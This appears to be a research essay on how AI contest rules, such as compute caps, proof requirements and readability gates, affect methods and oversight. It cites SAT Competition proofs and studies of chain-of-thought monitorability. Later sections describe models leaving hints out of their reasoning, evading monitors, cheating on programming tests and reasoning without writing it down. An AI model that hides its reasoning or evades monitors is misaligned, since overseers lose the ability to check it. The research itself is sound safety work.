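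Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room by about 5 points, from a typical level of 283, so five more rivals would lower it by roughly 9%. The researchers attribute this to weaker incentives, since each person was less likely to win. But a larger room was also more likely to produce one exceptional answer, and on some problems this outweighed the weaker incentives.

Adding rivals raised the best score on the more uncertain problems, which combined several areas of knowledge and left nobody sure which approach would work. One such problem asked for the chance of scoring in a basketball game, and required geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, only 66 submitted a solution and 47 got it right. On problems with a standard method, adding rivals lowered the best score. This pattern fits Ozdenoren and Erkurt's theoretical result that larger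 fields are better when a few attempts turn out far better than the rest.

Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the study can't test Che and Gale's recommendation to invite only two. It does suggest that organisers gain more from open entry when they want a new kind of readable system, which nobody yet knows how to build, than when they want a standard method tuned.

### Do limits make people more creative?

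Psychologists and management researchers have studied limits on resources more directly. In *Creativity and Innovation Under Constraints*, Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg (2019) reviewed 145 studies of limits on time, money, materials, working methods and the product itself. They argue that moderate constraint is best for creativity and innovation. People with no limits tend to settle for the first idea that comes to mind. A limit can rule out that idea and make the task a more interesting challenge, but a very tight one leaves too few workable options and discourages people.

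This theory is plausible, but organisers would find it hard to apply because nobody can say in advance whether ten minutes on eight H100 chips is a moderate or a severe limit. If researchers decide which level is best only after seeing the results, the theory can explain almost any outcome.

Laboratory tasks also differ from machine-learning research in ways that change the effect of a limit. A typical task, such as designing a toy from a few given shapes, takes minutes. Participants can't get around the limit by using more of another resource, as AI entrants often do. Laboratory judges usually reward originality, whereas AI leaderboards rank entries by accuracy, so an entrant may reach the top with a well-known method.

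A short task also ends before the methods a cap favours can become entrenched. Even the contest experiments lasted no more than two weeks.

Rules also affect who enters, which these contest experiments were not designed to measure. Graff Zivin and Lyons, for example, told entrants how the prize money would be divided only after registration had closed. That made the two groups comparable, but nobody could stay away because of the rule. In a real contest, a team whose method needs a lot of computation may not register because of a cap, so the cap could change which method wins even if nobody changes how they work.

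### The missing experiment on caps

None of these contest experiments varied a compute cap or required systems to be readable. The researchers kept resource limits the same to study something else. Boudreau and Lakhani limited every group to what an ordinary computer could run, and Lemus and Marshall allowed ten submissions a day in all their student contests. The experiments show that contest rules can change how much people work, how novel their entries are and how widely they search. For anyone who wants to use caps to steer AI, the main gap in the causal evidence is that these experiments don't estimate how a compute cap affects the choice of method or how much a readability rule reduces accuracy.

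The student contests suggest how researchers could test the effects of contest rules. They could give many small groups the same problem and randomly assign each group a loose or a tight run-time cap. Independently of the cap, they could require half of the groups to pass a readability check. Reviewers who did not know each group's rules would then classify the methods and try to predict how each system would behave on new inputs.

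The researchers would have to compare whole groups instead of individuals, because members of a group influence one another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, they would need about 64 groups under each cap, or 128 in total. The same 128 groups could also test the gate if its effect did not depend much on the cap. At five people per group, this would take 640 participants, about 60% more than Lemus and Marshall recruited for their larger experiment.

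Months of serious machine-learning work by 640 people would be very expensive. Using AI agents could make a first version of the experiment much cheaper, and Prime Intellect has already had agents carry out thousands of training runs for the NanoGPT speedrun. Researchers could give copies of the same agent different caps and compare the methods they chose. The results would apply directly only to agents, but most Parameter Golf entrants already used agents to help write their entries.

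## Contests that required checkable or supervisable behaviour

Nobody has tested a readability rule experimentally, but several contests have asked for some kind of oversight directly. The SAT Competition makes logic programs prove some of their answers, and SV-COMP asks for something similar from tools that look for bugs in software. In MineRL BASALT, people judged how agents behaved in the video game Minecraft. The DARPA Robotics Challenge tested robots that worked under human operators, and a 2018 challenge from the credit-scoring company FICO asked for explanations of lending decisions. The rules differed in what they made a gate, what they scored and what they capped:

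| Contest | Gate | Score | Main cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Competition, main track | A valid proof for each "no solution" answer | Solving time | 5,000 seconds a problem |
| SV-COMP | For full marks, evidence that another tool confirms | Correct answers, with large penalties for wrong ones | 15 minutes a problem |
| MineRL BASALT | No required method | Human judgments | Training compute and human feedback |
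| DARPA Robotics Challenge | No oversight requirement | Tasks completed, then time | Communication with the robot |
| FICO challenge | An explanation with the predictions | Judges' assessments | No computing limit |

### Why "no solution" is hard to trust

A SAT solver looks for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that satisfy all of its clauses. Each clause requires at least one of several conditions to hold. Engineers can write a formula that has a solution exactly when a chip design can fail in a particular way. If the solver correctly reports that there is no solution, the design is safe from that failure.

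Anyone can check a solution by putting its values into the formula, but checking that no solution exists is much harder. A formula with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations of values, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Solvers use reasoning to avoid most of this work, but their code is complicated, and a bug can make them miss a solution. *Certified Dominance and Symmetry Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (Bogaerts, Gocht et al., 2022) describes a solver that won a track of the 2013 competition partly because of a bug in how it read the input, which could make it declare a formula unsolvable before it had started to solve it.

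A proof lets a separate program check the reasoning. Heule and Biere, in *Satisfiability Solvers*, give an example with three variables and six clauses:

- a or c
- not a, or b
- not a, or not b
- a, or not b
- not b, or c
- b, or not c

The proof has three lines: "not b", "c", and an empty clause, which stands for a contradiction. The checker tests each line by assuming the opposite and following the consequences:

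1. Suppose b is true. The third clause then makes a false, but the fourth makes a true. So b must be false.
2. Suppose c is false. The first clause then makes a true, but the second makes a false, because b is false. So c must be true.
3. With b false and c true, the last clause fails. The formula has no solution.

This is already a valid proof in DRAT, the competition's main format for years. DRAT also lets a solver list clauses it no longer needs, so the checker has fewer to search. More importantly, a solver can add a clause that doesn't follow from the formula, as long as a solvable formula stays solvable. The solver names one condition in the new clause. For each existing clause that contains the opposite condition, the checker joins the rest of that clause to the new one and applies the test above to the result. If every result passes, any solution that breaks the new clause can be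 repaired by making the named condition true.

Solvers can therefore add new variables. The documentation for *DRAT-trim*, the standard checker, gives an example of six clauses that pair each of three variables with each of two others, as in "1 or 4" and "1 or 5". Together they mean that either the first three variables are all true or the last two are. A new variable that records which of these holds reduces the six clauses to five. For two groups of ten variables, the same method would replace 100 clauses with 20.

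### How proofs became compulsory

The 2011 SAT Competition rules required no proofs in the main track, but solvers that could supply them had a separate track. In 2013 proofs became compulsory in the tracks for unsolvable formulas. Entrants could choose from several formats, but SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014) reports that they all picked one based on the simple test in the example. In 2014 the organisers accepted only DRAT. *SAT Competition 2016* (Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo, 2017) reports that by 2016 the main track required it too.

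Solvers adapted quickly because proofs in the format were easy to write. A modern solver learns a new clause each time it reaches a dead end, so it can produce most of a proof by writing those clauses to a file. Heule and Biere report that adding proof output took only small changes to two popular solvers, and that about half of the entrants in the competitions after 2013 could write proofs, including the strongest. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) lists ease of writing proofs as the first design goal.

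An older format, the resolution proof, also records which earlier clauses each step uses. Such proofs are quicker to check but much larger and harder to produce. SAT Competition (2020) gave these drawbacks as the reason for not accepting them, and noted that no recent entrant had shown interest in providing them.

The easier format moved the work of finding the relevant clauses from the solver to the checker. Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023) note that checking a proof can take several times as long as solving the problem. The organisers therefore give the checker 45,000 seconds, nine times the solver's limit. Storage was also a problem, since a few proofs in 2014 exceeded 100 gigabytes. A compact version of the format later cut file sizes by about two-thirds.

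The proof requirement applies to each problem separately. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) explains that a solver scores the number of seconds it takes, or 10,000 if it fails, and the lowest score wins. A solver that answers "no solution" after 100 seconds scores 100 if the checker accepts its proof in time and 10,000 if the checker runs out of time. Checking time doesn't otherwise affect the score, so entrants have no reason to write a proof that takes one hour to check instead of twelve if both are within the limit, as theory predicts for a requirement that rewards nothing beyond the minimum.

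Of the 64 solvers in the 2020 main track, the organisers demoted four for invalid proofs and disqualified six for reporting solutions that didn't satisfy the formula. They also ran accepted proofs through a second checker whose code had a machine-checked proof of correctness. The second checker sometimes ran out of time or memory, but it never rejected an accepted proof.

In practice, entrants had to satisfy the checker, not the written standard. *Frying the Egg Roasting the Chicken* (2020) found that a large fraction of the proofs from a recent competition broke the DRAT rules. Many solvers' proofs contained unintended deletions of a type that the checker, DRAT-trim, ignores. The answers were still sound, because the proofs DRAT-trim accepted were valid without those lines. But a checker that followed the standard strictly would have rejected many of them.

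### Techniques that the rule kept out

Symmetry breaking was the most valuable technique lost to the requirement for checkable proofs. Suppose a formula encodes the question of whether ten pigeons can fit into nine holes with one pigeon in each. The holes are interchangeable, so a solver that has ruled out putting the first pigeon in hole 1 need not try the other eight. It can add a constraint that puts the first pigeon in hole 1. This constraint doesn't follow from the formula, but it can't make a solvable problem unsolvable, because any solution could be rearranged to satisfy it. Without such constraints, ordinary clause-by-clause proofs for this family of problems grow exponentially.

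DRAT can justify one symmetry-breaking constraint, but a second may be harder to justify. Once the first pigeon has to be in hole 1, the holes are no longer interchangeable, and rearranging a solution to satisfy the second constraint could break the first. Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo wrote that DRAT could express symmetry breaking, but Bogaerts and colleagues explain that researchers knew how to do this only in simple cases, such as swapping two variables. The known methods could not handle even a rotation of three variables.

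In the 2016 competition, BreakIDCOMiniSatPS used symmetry breaking but couldn't write proofs, so it could compete only in the "No-Limits" track. It won there, solving 178 of 350 problems against 162 for the runner-up. That 10% lead is only a rough measure of the value of symmetry breaking, and so of what the proof rule excluded, because the solvers also differed in other ways.

Reasoning about parity had a similar problem. A parity constraint requires an odd or even number of certain variables to be true, and solvers can combine many of them efficiently by treating them as simultaneous equations. *DRAT proofs for XOR reasoning* (2016) reports that 71% of the application problems in the 2014 competition contained parity constraints, but none of the leading solvers could write proofs for this method, so they had to switch it off in tracks that required proofs. The loss was probably much smaller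 than 71% suggests, because a solver can often handle a few parity constraints by ordinary means. Soos and Bryant eventually made one solver translate its parity reasoning into standard proofs (*Proof Generation for CDCL Solvers Using Gauss-Jordan Elimination*, 2023).

The overall winner of the 2023 main track, SBVA-CaDiCaL, combined an established solver with the variable-inventing trick described above, which can be expressed in a few lines of DRAT. We would expect this result if the proof requirement were steering entrants towards methods with easy proofs, though the trick might have won without the requirement.

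### A richer format

General symmetry breaking needed a different kind of proof. Bogaerts and colleagues extended a checker called VeriPB, which works with sums instead of clauses, so "a or b" becomes a + b ≥ 1. They order all possible solutions like words in a dictionary. A solver may add a symmetry constraint if it can turn any solution that breaks the constraint into an earlier solution of the original formula. Since the list is finite, these replacements must end at a solution that satisfies all the added constraints. The solver can justify each constraint without going back to the previous ones.

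Bogaerts and colleagues tried this on 1,089 problems from past competitions, all of which contained symmetries. Writing proofs slowed the symmetry-breaking step by no more than 32% on 99% of the problems. The solver then solved 721 problems, and the checker confirmed 671 of the results. The solver needed symmetry breaking for 84 of the problems it solved, and the checker confirmed 81 of those. However, they allowed 100,000 seconds for checking, more than twice the competition's limit.

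SAT Competition's *Call for Verified Proof Checkers* (2022) invited proposals for new proof formats, provided that each checker was formally verified and ran in time polynomial in the size of the formula and proof. VeriPB was one of the options in 2023, and some of its developers entered a symmetry-breaking solver, BreakID-Kissat. *The Results of SAT Competition 2023* (Balyo, Heule and colleagues, 2023) includes an additional ranking that counts a problem as solved even if the checker ran out of time. BreakID-Kissat placed near the bottom of the ordinary ranking but second in this one, and it received a special prize. The proof requirement no longer excluded symmetry breaking in principle, but slow checking still kept it from competing for the main awards.

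Part of the delay came from the very large numbers the 2022 method uses to put solutions in dictionary order. It gives each variable twice the weight of the next, so with 1,000 variables the largest weight has about 300 digits. In *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables*, Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2025) replaced these weights with extra variables and made the process orders of magnitude faster. They still described symmetry breaking as outside the mainstream of SAT solving, and thought the community's insistence on proofs was a more important reason for this than the computation needed to find symmetries.

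### Did the proofs last?

The SAT Competition's proof requirement has outlasted its original format. The main track still requires proofs in 2026, but entrants can choose between three families of checkers (SAT Competition, *Output Format*). Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues (2024) report that companies also use proofs outside the contest, and that other programs analyse them, for example to find which part of a formula makes it unsolvable. The solver CaDiCaL can write proofs in four formats (Biere, Faller and colleagues, 2024). PB Competition (2026), a contest for solvers that work with sums of true-or-false variables, has also adopted VeriPB.

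Solvers that run on many processors are the main exception. The 2020 organisers did not ask them for proofs because there was no good way to produce proofs efficiently. According to *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving*, by Götz, Dörr and Schreiber, developers have since had two options. They can gather every processor's reasoning into one file, which becomes a bottleneck in large systems, or check the reasoning as it happens, which leaves no proof to inspect later.

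SMT-COMP, a neighbouring contest for solvers that also handle things like arithmetic, took a gentler approach. In 2023 it invited teams to exhibit a proof-producing solver with a checker for that solver's proof format, and asked a panel of experts for a qualitative assessment. None of the five tracks in the contest's rules (SMT-COMP, 2026) is for proofs. Proofs are harder to standardise when solvers reason about many different things, so the lack of a proof requirement is probably a result of that difficulty as well as a cause of slower progress.

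A SAT proof is a clear example of checkable output, but it isn't necessarily readable. Nobody can follow a 100-gigabyte proof line by line, and the proof doesn't show why the solver tried one possibility before another.

### Evidence about whole programs

In SV-COMP, the yearly Competition on Software Verification, tools must determine whether a program can do something forbidden, such as reach a line marked as an error. A tool has to support its answer with a file called a witness. If the tool reports a bug, the witness describes a path through the program that leads to it. If the tool reports that the program is safe, the witness gives facts that stay true throughout the run. For example, if a variable starts at 0 and a loop keeps adding 2, the fact that the variable is always even proves it can never equal 7.

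A tool earns one point for correctly reporting a bug and two for correctly reporting that a program is safe. It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for wrongly calling a program safe, so it has little to gain by guessing. The organisers began requiring evidence for bug reports in 2015 and for safety reports in 2017.

Witnesses give weaker assurance than SAT proofs because the tools that check them are usually complicated verifiers themselves. A checker given an almost empty witness may also prove the program safe on its own, so its confirmation provides little evidence about the first tool's reasoning. SV-COMP still uses witnesses and has developed a newer format for them, but after more than a decade it still has no small, formally verified checker that can confirm every answer.

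### Human judges in Minecraft

The organisers of MineRL BASALT, a contest held in 2021 and 2022, wanted to encourage AI systems that learn from human feedback. They set four tasks in Minecraft: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house that matches its neighbours. The tasks had no reward function, meaning no formula for scoring an agent's performance. Instead, people watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one, and a rating system like those used in chess turned their choices into scores.

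The rules limited training compute and human feedback, and the organisers planned to retrain potentially winning entries within those limits. They recommended learning from feedback but didn't require it. Entrants could also use a large set of recordings of people performing the tasks.

The 2021 winners, team KAIROS, used feedback for only one part of their system. People labelled images to train a network to recognise, for instance, whether a cave was in view. A second network learned to move around by imitating the recordings, and hand-written rules chose what to do in each situation. The team compared this design with a purely learned agent and a purely hand-written one, and human judges preferred the combination. Other leading teams that year made more use of learning from human data, and the organisers were pleased with the variety of methods.

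In 2022 entrants could start from a model that OpenAI had trained on about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos. The winning team combined it with image recognition and scripts. The runners-up searched the recordings for the moment most like the current one and copied what the player had done. Both approaches relied on human examples. The contest's main aim was for agents to improve through repeated human judgments of their behaviour, but neither approach used such judgments because scripts and imitation took fewer resources to get good ratings.

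The hand-written parts made the agent easier to oversee, since a person can read a rule that makes it stop walking when it sees a cave. The judges didn't reward this, because they saw only videos. The contest's clearest legacy is a public collection of nearly 14,000 recordings and over 3,000 human comparisons. Training from human feedback became standard for language models in the same period, but AI companies had begun adopting it before the contest, for their own reasons.

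### A cap that reduced supervision

DARPA designed its Robotics Challenge after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, when radiation kept people from doing urgent repairs. In the 2015 finals, 23 teams each had an hour to get a robot through eight tasks, including driving a car, turning a valve and climbing stairs. The operators worked out of sight of the course and relied on the data their robot sent back.

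DARPA limited how closely operators could supervise their robots by deliberately making the connection between them poor. One link worked all the time but carried only 9,600 bits a second, so a one-megabyte picture would take about 14 minutes to send. A much faster link carried images from the robot, but it cut out for up to 30 seconds at a time while the robot was indoors. DARPA wanted to simulate a disaster and to favour robots that could carry on without constant instructions.

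Leading teams responded by giving their robots higher-level instructions. An operator might mark a valve in a three-dimensional model of the scene and let the robot work out how to reach and turn it. The operator often reviewed the planned movement before the robot carried it out. The South Korean team KAIST won the $2 million first prize by finishing all eight tasks in under 45 minutes. Two other teams completed the course.

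Reducing operators' control did not always make the robots less safe. Christopher Atkeson and other participants, who collected the teams' accounts afterwards, found that operator mistakes had caused many of the failures. A person who approves a whole movement may also understand the robot's behaviour better than one who steers each joint. But during a blackout nobody could see a fall coming in time to prevent it. Teams were scored on completed tasks, so an operator's ability to intervene improved the score only when it helped the robot finish.

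DARPA continued in this direction with its Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021. Teams of robots explored tunnels and caves where radio signals often failed, and only one person could supervise each team's robots. Contests that run AI agents offline for hours also limit human supervision, whether or not that is their purpose. If an agent would normally stop and ask permission, its developer has to remove that step or lose points, because nobody is available to answer.

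### An interpretable entry in a contest about black boxes

The FICO challenge gave entrants data on about 10,000 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes. Entrants had to predict which applicants would repay and explain the predictions. The organisers expected entrants to train a black box, a model too complicated to understand directly, and then produce explanations for it.

In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Cynthia Rudin and Joanna Radin describe how Rudin's team at Duke University refused to submit a black box. The team found that a model people could read was about as accurate as the best black boxes it tried. The model sorted the information about each applicant into ten groups, such as late payments, gave each group a risk score, and combined the ten scores into a final one. The team also built an interactive display that let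 a loan officer see how much each group had contributed.

The entry didn't win. After the deadline, the organisers decided that the judges would not use interactive displays, so the judges never tried the feature that best showed how the model worked. After a separate assessment, FICO gave the team its own recognition award. A group at IBM Research won the main prize with a model made up of short rules, which was also readable.

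Rudin and Radin argue that people too readily assume accuracy requires a black box. An explanation added afterwards can be wrong about what the model did, whereas the Duke model's scores are the actual calculation. The result is good evidence for credit data, where each column already means something and even the best models make many mistakes. It is much weaker evidence for images or language, where the inputs are pixels or words and simple models do far worse. AlexNot, the readable program-search system in the ARC Prize, illustrates how large that gap can be on harder problems.

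The organisers asked for explanations but did not require a readable model, so they received both readable models and black boxes and could compare them. Requiring readable models would have excluded the black boxes and hidden the fact that they had almost no advantage. American lenders already had a reason to prefer readable models, since the law requires them to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected.

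### Recent contests for interpretability and proof

Contests on the internals of language models are still small. The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop, on interpreting language models, held one with two tracks. In the first, entrants had to identify a circuit, the part of a network responsible for a particular task, and were scored on how much of the network's behaviour remained when only that part was active. Three teams submitted eight methods and improved on existing results, mostly by combining earlier techniques. Only one team entered the second track, on locating a specific piece of information in the network's internal numbers. Like the White-Box Estimation Challenge, this contest replaced the vague goal of understanding a network with something a computer can measure. A good score shows that a method found parts that matter, but a person may still not understand what those parts do.

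Computer-checkable proofs are optional at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and AI systems have done well on its problems both with and without them. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard. Most of their solutions were in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but people first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took days. A year later Google's entry worked directly from the English text, wrote its proofs in ordinary prose within the students' time limit, and reached gold-medal standard. The company Harmonic also solved five of the six problems that year, with proofs in Lean.

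Human graders can read an Olympiad proof of a few pages, so Google lost no points by giving up machine checking, and it avoided having to translate problems into a formal language. SAT solvers can't rely on human graders in the main track, where they get credit for showing that a formula is unsatisfiable only if a checker accepts the proof.

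## Whether efficient systems are easier to oversee

Few contests require proofs or human approval. In those that don't, a resource cap can improve oversight only as a side effect, by favouring systems that are easier to read, check, inspect or supervise. Researchers have partly tested in laboratories whether efficient systems have these properties, mostly using models that never entered a contest. The results differ by property, and for readable reasoning they also depend on how a system saves computation.

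### How researchers test monitorability

To test monitorability, researchers need a fact about a model's behaviour that they know and a monitor has to work out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents 13 tests of this kind. The monitor is another language model, which reads the tested model's chain of thought, its actions and answers, or all of these. The tests work in three ways:

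- Researchers change the problem, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer.
- They set a problem with only a few possible routes to the solution, and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model took.
- They set a task in which they can measure misbehaviour directly, such as cheating on a programming test, and check whether the monitor detects it.

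In the simplest case, the monitor's score is the share of dishonest runs it flags multiplied by the share of honest runs it clears. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the dishonest runs and 10 of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores zero because it clears no honest runs, and one that flags runs by tossing a coin scores about 0.25.

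In almost every test, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. The chain-of-thought monitors did badly on one test of whether a model was trying too hard to please the user. Models also became easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, so contests that limit run-time computation may make models harder to oversee.

Extra text doesn't always help, however. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints into test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

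A likely explanation is that written reasoning reveals most when the model needs it to reach the answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing on tasks too hard to do without written reasoning. But a model can use a simple hint without mentioning it, even if it writes at length about other things.

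### A smaller model or a shorter answer

A developer can save computation by running a smaller model or by having a large one write less, and the two have opposite effects on how easy the model is to monitor. OpenAI trained a series of models whose initial training computation varied by a factor of about 100, gave them all the same further training on mathematics, science and programming, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly.

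The smaller model was slightly less capable and needed more computation, drawbacks that OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 2,000 tokens uses about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, while one with 10 billion parameters that writes 50,000 tokens uses about 10¹⁵, two and a half times as many. A cap on run-time computation between those two amounts would exclude the smaller model, which is easier to monitor, while a size cap of 20 billion parameters would exclude the larger one.

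Larger models do more computation per token, so they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or added mistakes to them, and found a similar pattern. On most tasks, the answers of larger models depended less on the written steps. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well, so its result is tentative.

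The ARC Prize limits both memory and time, so it pushes entrants both toward and away from systems that are easier to oversee. Its time limit allowed a model with 27 billion parameters about 62,000 tokens per grid, so it probably did little harm to readability. A limit of a few seconds per puzzle would do more harm.

Developers can also train a model to be brief, for instance by rewarding short reasoning. OpenAI lists this among the ways training could reduce monitorability, since a limit on time or tokens encourages shorter reasoning. In two of its large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then stayed about level. But OpenAI followed each run over time and did not compare training with and without a length penalty, so the penalty's effect is still unknown.

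Brevity may also make it easier for a model to leave things out on purpose. Researchers test how well a model can control what it reveals by telling it to avoid certain content in its chain of thought. A March 2026 OpenAI study found that models were surprisingly bad at this and got worse as they reasoned for longer, though larger models were somewhat better. The study also found that this control fell with more training after the initial stage, but later work suggests that this is not a general rule. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase control, as can training on text written by other models.

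Organisers who need a tight run-time cap could recover some of the information lost by questioning the models afterwards. OpenAI asked models whether they had used a hint or done anything suspicious, with their earlier reasoning still in context. This made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had originally reasoned little. The new chain of thought was more useful to the monitor than the reply. Organisers could leave these questions out of the computing budget, since only the reviewers need them.

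### Better predictions and unwritten reasoning

Wang and colleagues also identified a problem for contests that reward accurate prediction of text. They found that models with lower perplexity were better at solving problems without writing any reasoning. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It equals e raised to the power of the loss, so the NanoGPT speedrun's target loss of 3.28 is a perplexity of about 27, as if the model were choosing evenly between 27 tokens. Parameter Golf's score, bits per byte, expresses the same kind of loss in different units.

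Both contests therefore reward the quality that Wang and colleagues link to unwritten reasoning. The contest models are far too small for this to matter, but companies use some of the methods in large models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence from several sources and also finds a strong correlation. A correlation can't show that every method that lowers perplexity has the same effect, but it is evidence against the hope that more efficient training doesn't affect oversight.

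Leading models can already solve harder problems without writing out their working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, estimated how long a good competition student would need for the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve this way. The estimate was about 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and at most 6 minutes for the models tested before it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than expected. The models involved are among the most capable, so the trend reflects growing ability as well as any gain in efficiency.

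### Latent reasoning

The number of layers in a network limits how many steps in a row the network can take before it writes a token. A network with 60 layers can take 60 steps, or 240 if it runs the same layers four times, and none of the extra steps appears as text.

Latent reasoning also carries more information from one step to the next than written reasoning does. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits. A list of 4,096 internal numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. Networks probably use only part of that capacity, but the gap explains why writing out every step looks wasteful to someone trying to save computation.

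Contest entrants have built such systems at small scale, including the Tiny Recursive Model in the ARC Prize. In September 2026 the question became important for commercial models too. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a news report that OpenAI had used repeated layers in Astra. Hashim explains that repeated layers appeal commercially because they get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. A size cap makes them attractive to contest entrants for the same reason.

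OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. But according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra's chain of thought was less revealing than those of earlier models. Limiting depth alone may therefore not keep models monitorable, because a better-trained network can do more with the same number of steps.

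Researchers are trying to read a network's internal numbers directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on an improved tool that lists the concepts a network represents at each layer, including intermediate results it has not written out. Anthropic has also trained its Claude models to translate their own internal activity into text. These tools may make latent reasoning less of a problem, but errors in a translation can be hard to detect because there is no original text to compare it with.

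Latent reasoning matters much less for oversight when a solver outputs proofs, because the proofs can be checked. But a run-time cap that counts the time spent writing and checking proofs will discourage their use. Programs can also be checked, though less fully. The coding agents that did well in the 2026 ARC Prize wrote programs within the cap and tested them on the solved examples.

### Does small mean understandable?

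A very small network has fewer weights to examine, but each part can be harder to interpret because the network has less space to store information. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store features, meaning separate facts about the input, using fewer internal numbers than there were features. When features rarely occurred together, a network with only two numbers could store five of them, arranged like the points of a pentagon. Each number then helped represent several features, so it had no single meaning.

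With five numbers instead of two, the network could have given each feature its own. A size cap takes away those extra numbers. In the pentagon, neighbouring features point 72 degrees apart, so reading one also picks up 31% of its neighbour's signal (the cosine of 72 degrees). The network can tolerate this interference if neighbouring features are seldom active at once, but it makes the features harder for an observer to tell apart.

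*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests the idea on real language models. The researchers tried to explain one weight at a time and checked whether each explanation held up. They succeeded for a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse networks, which are trained to have mostly zero weights. They could not do the same in ordinary dense networks, including Pythia-70m, which is tiny by current standards at about 70 million parameters. In this test, sparse connections therefore mattered more than small size.

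The sparse design comes from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who describe it in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained networks on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each artificial neuron then had only a few connections, which researchers could follow by hand.

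One task was to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. The researchers removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance on the task, then studied the circuit that was left. In one circuit, one neuron detected that a quotation had begun and another recorded which kind of mark it used. A later part of the network found the opening mark and copied its type. Across the tasks, circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense networks with a similar loss. Deleting only the circuit from the full network badly damaged its performance, which is good evidence that the network relied on that circuit for the task.

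Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense one of the same ability, because current chips are designed for dense arithmetic and sparse networks are harder to train. If a dense entry took the ten minutes allowed in Parameter Golf, an equally good sparse one would take between 17 hours and a week.

Parameter Golf's size cap would be much less of an obstacle. If one weight in a thousand is non-zero, storing each non-zero weight takes about 11.4 bits for its position and 8 bits for a one-byte value. The 16 megabytes would then hold about 6.6 million non-zero weights, compared with 16 million one-byte weights in a dense network. An organiser who wanted inspectable networks could keep such a size cap but would have to allow much more training time.

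Gao and colleagues also found that a larger sparse network could be easier to interpret than a smaller one of equal ability. But they had trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In early experiments, they trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with connections that translate between the two. If this works at larger scale, a contest could run the efficient dense network and use the sparse one for inspection, so most of the extra computation would fall outside a run-time cap.

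Researchers who study the largest models have become less ambitious about explaining them completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full account of how a network works and now concentrates on research that can help with safety in 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Anthropic already uses monitors based on models' internal activity, but its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

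### What compression does to safety behaviour

Contest entrants often compress a model that a company has already trained to refuse harmful requests and follow instructions. Compression can weaken the effects of this training even when the model still does well on the contest's task. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested compressed language models for qualities such as fairness, privacy and resistance to misleading prompts. Storing each weight in four bits left these qualities about as good as in the original model, and moderate quantization improved some of them. Storing each weight in three bits made them significantly worse, as did pruning half of the weights.

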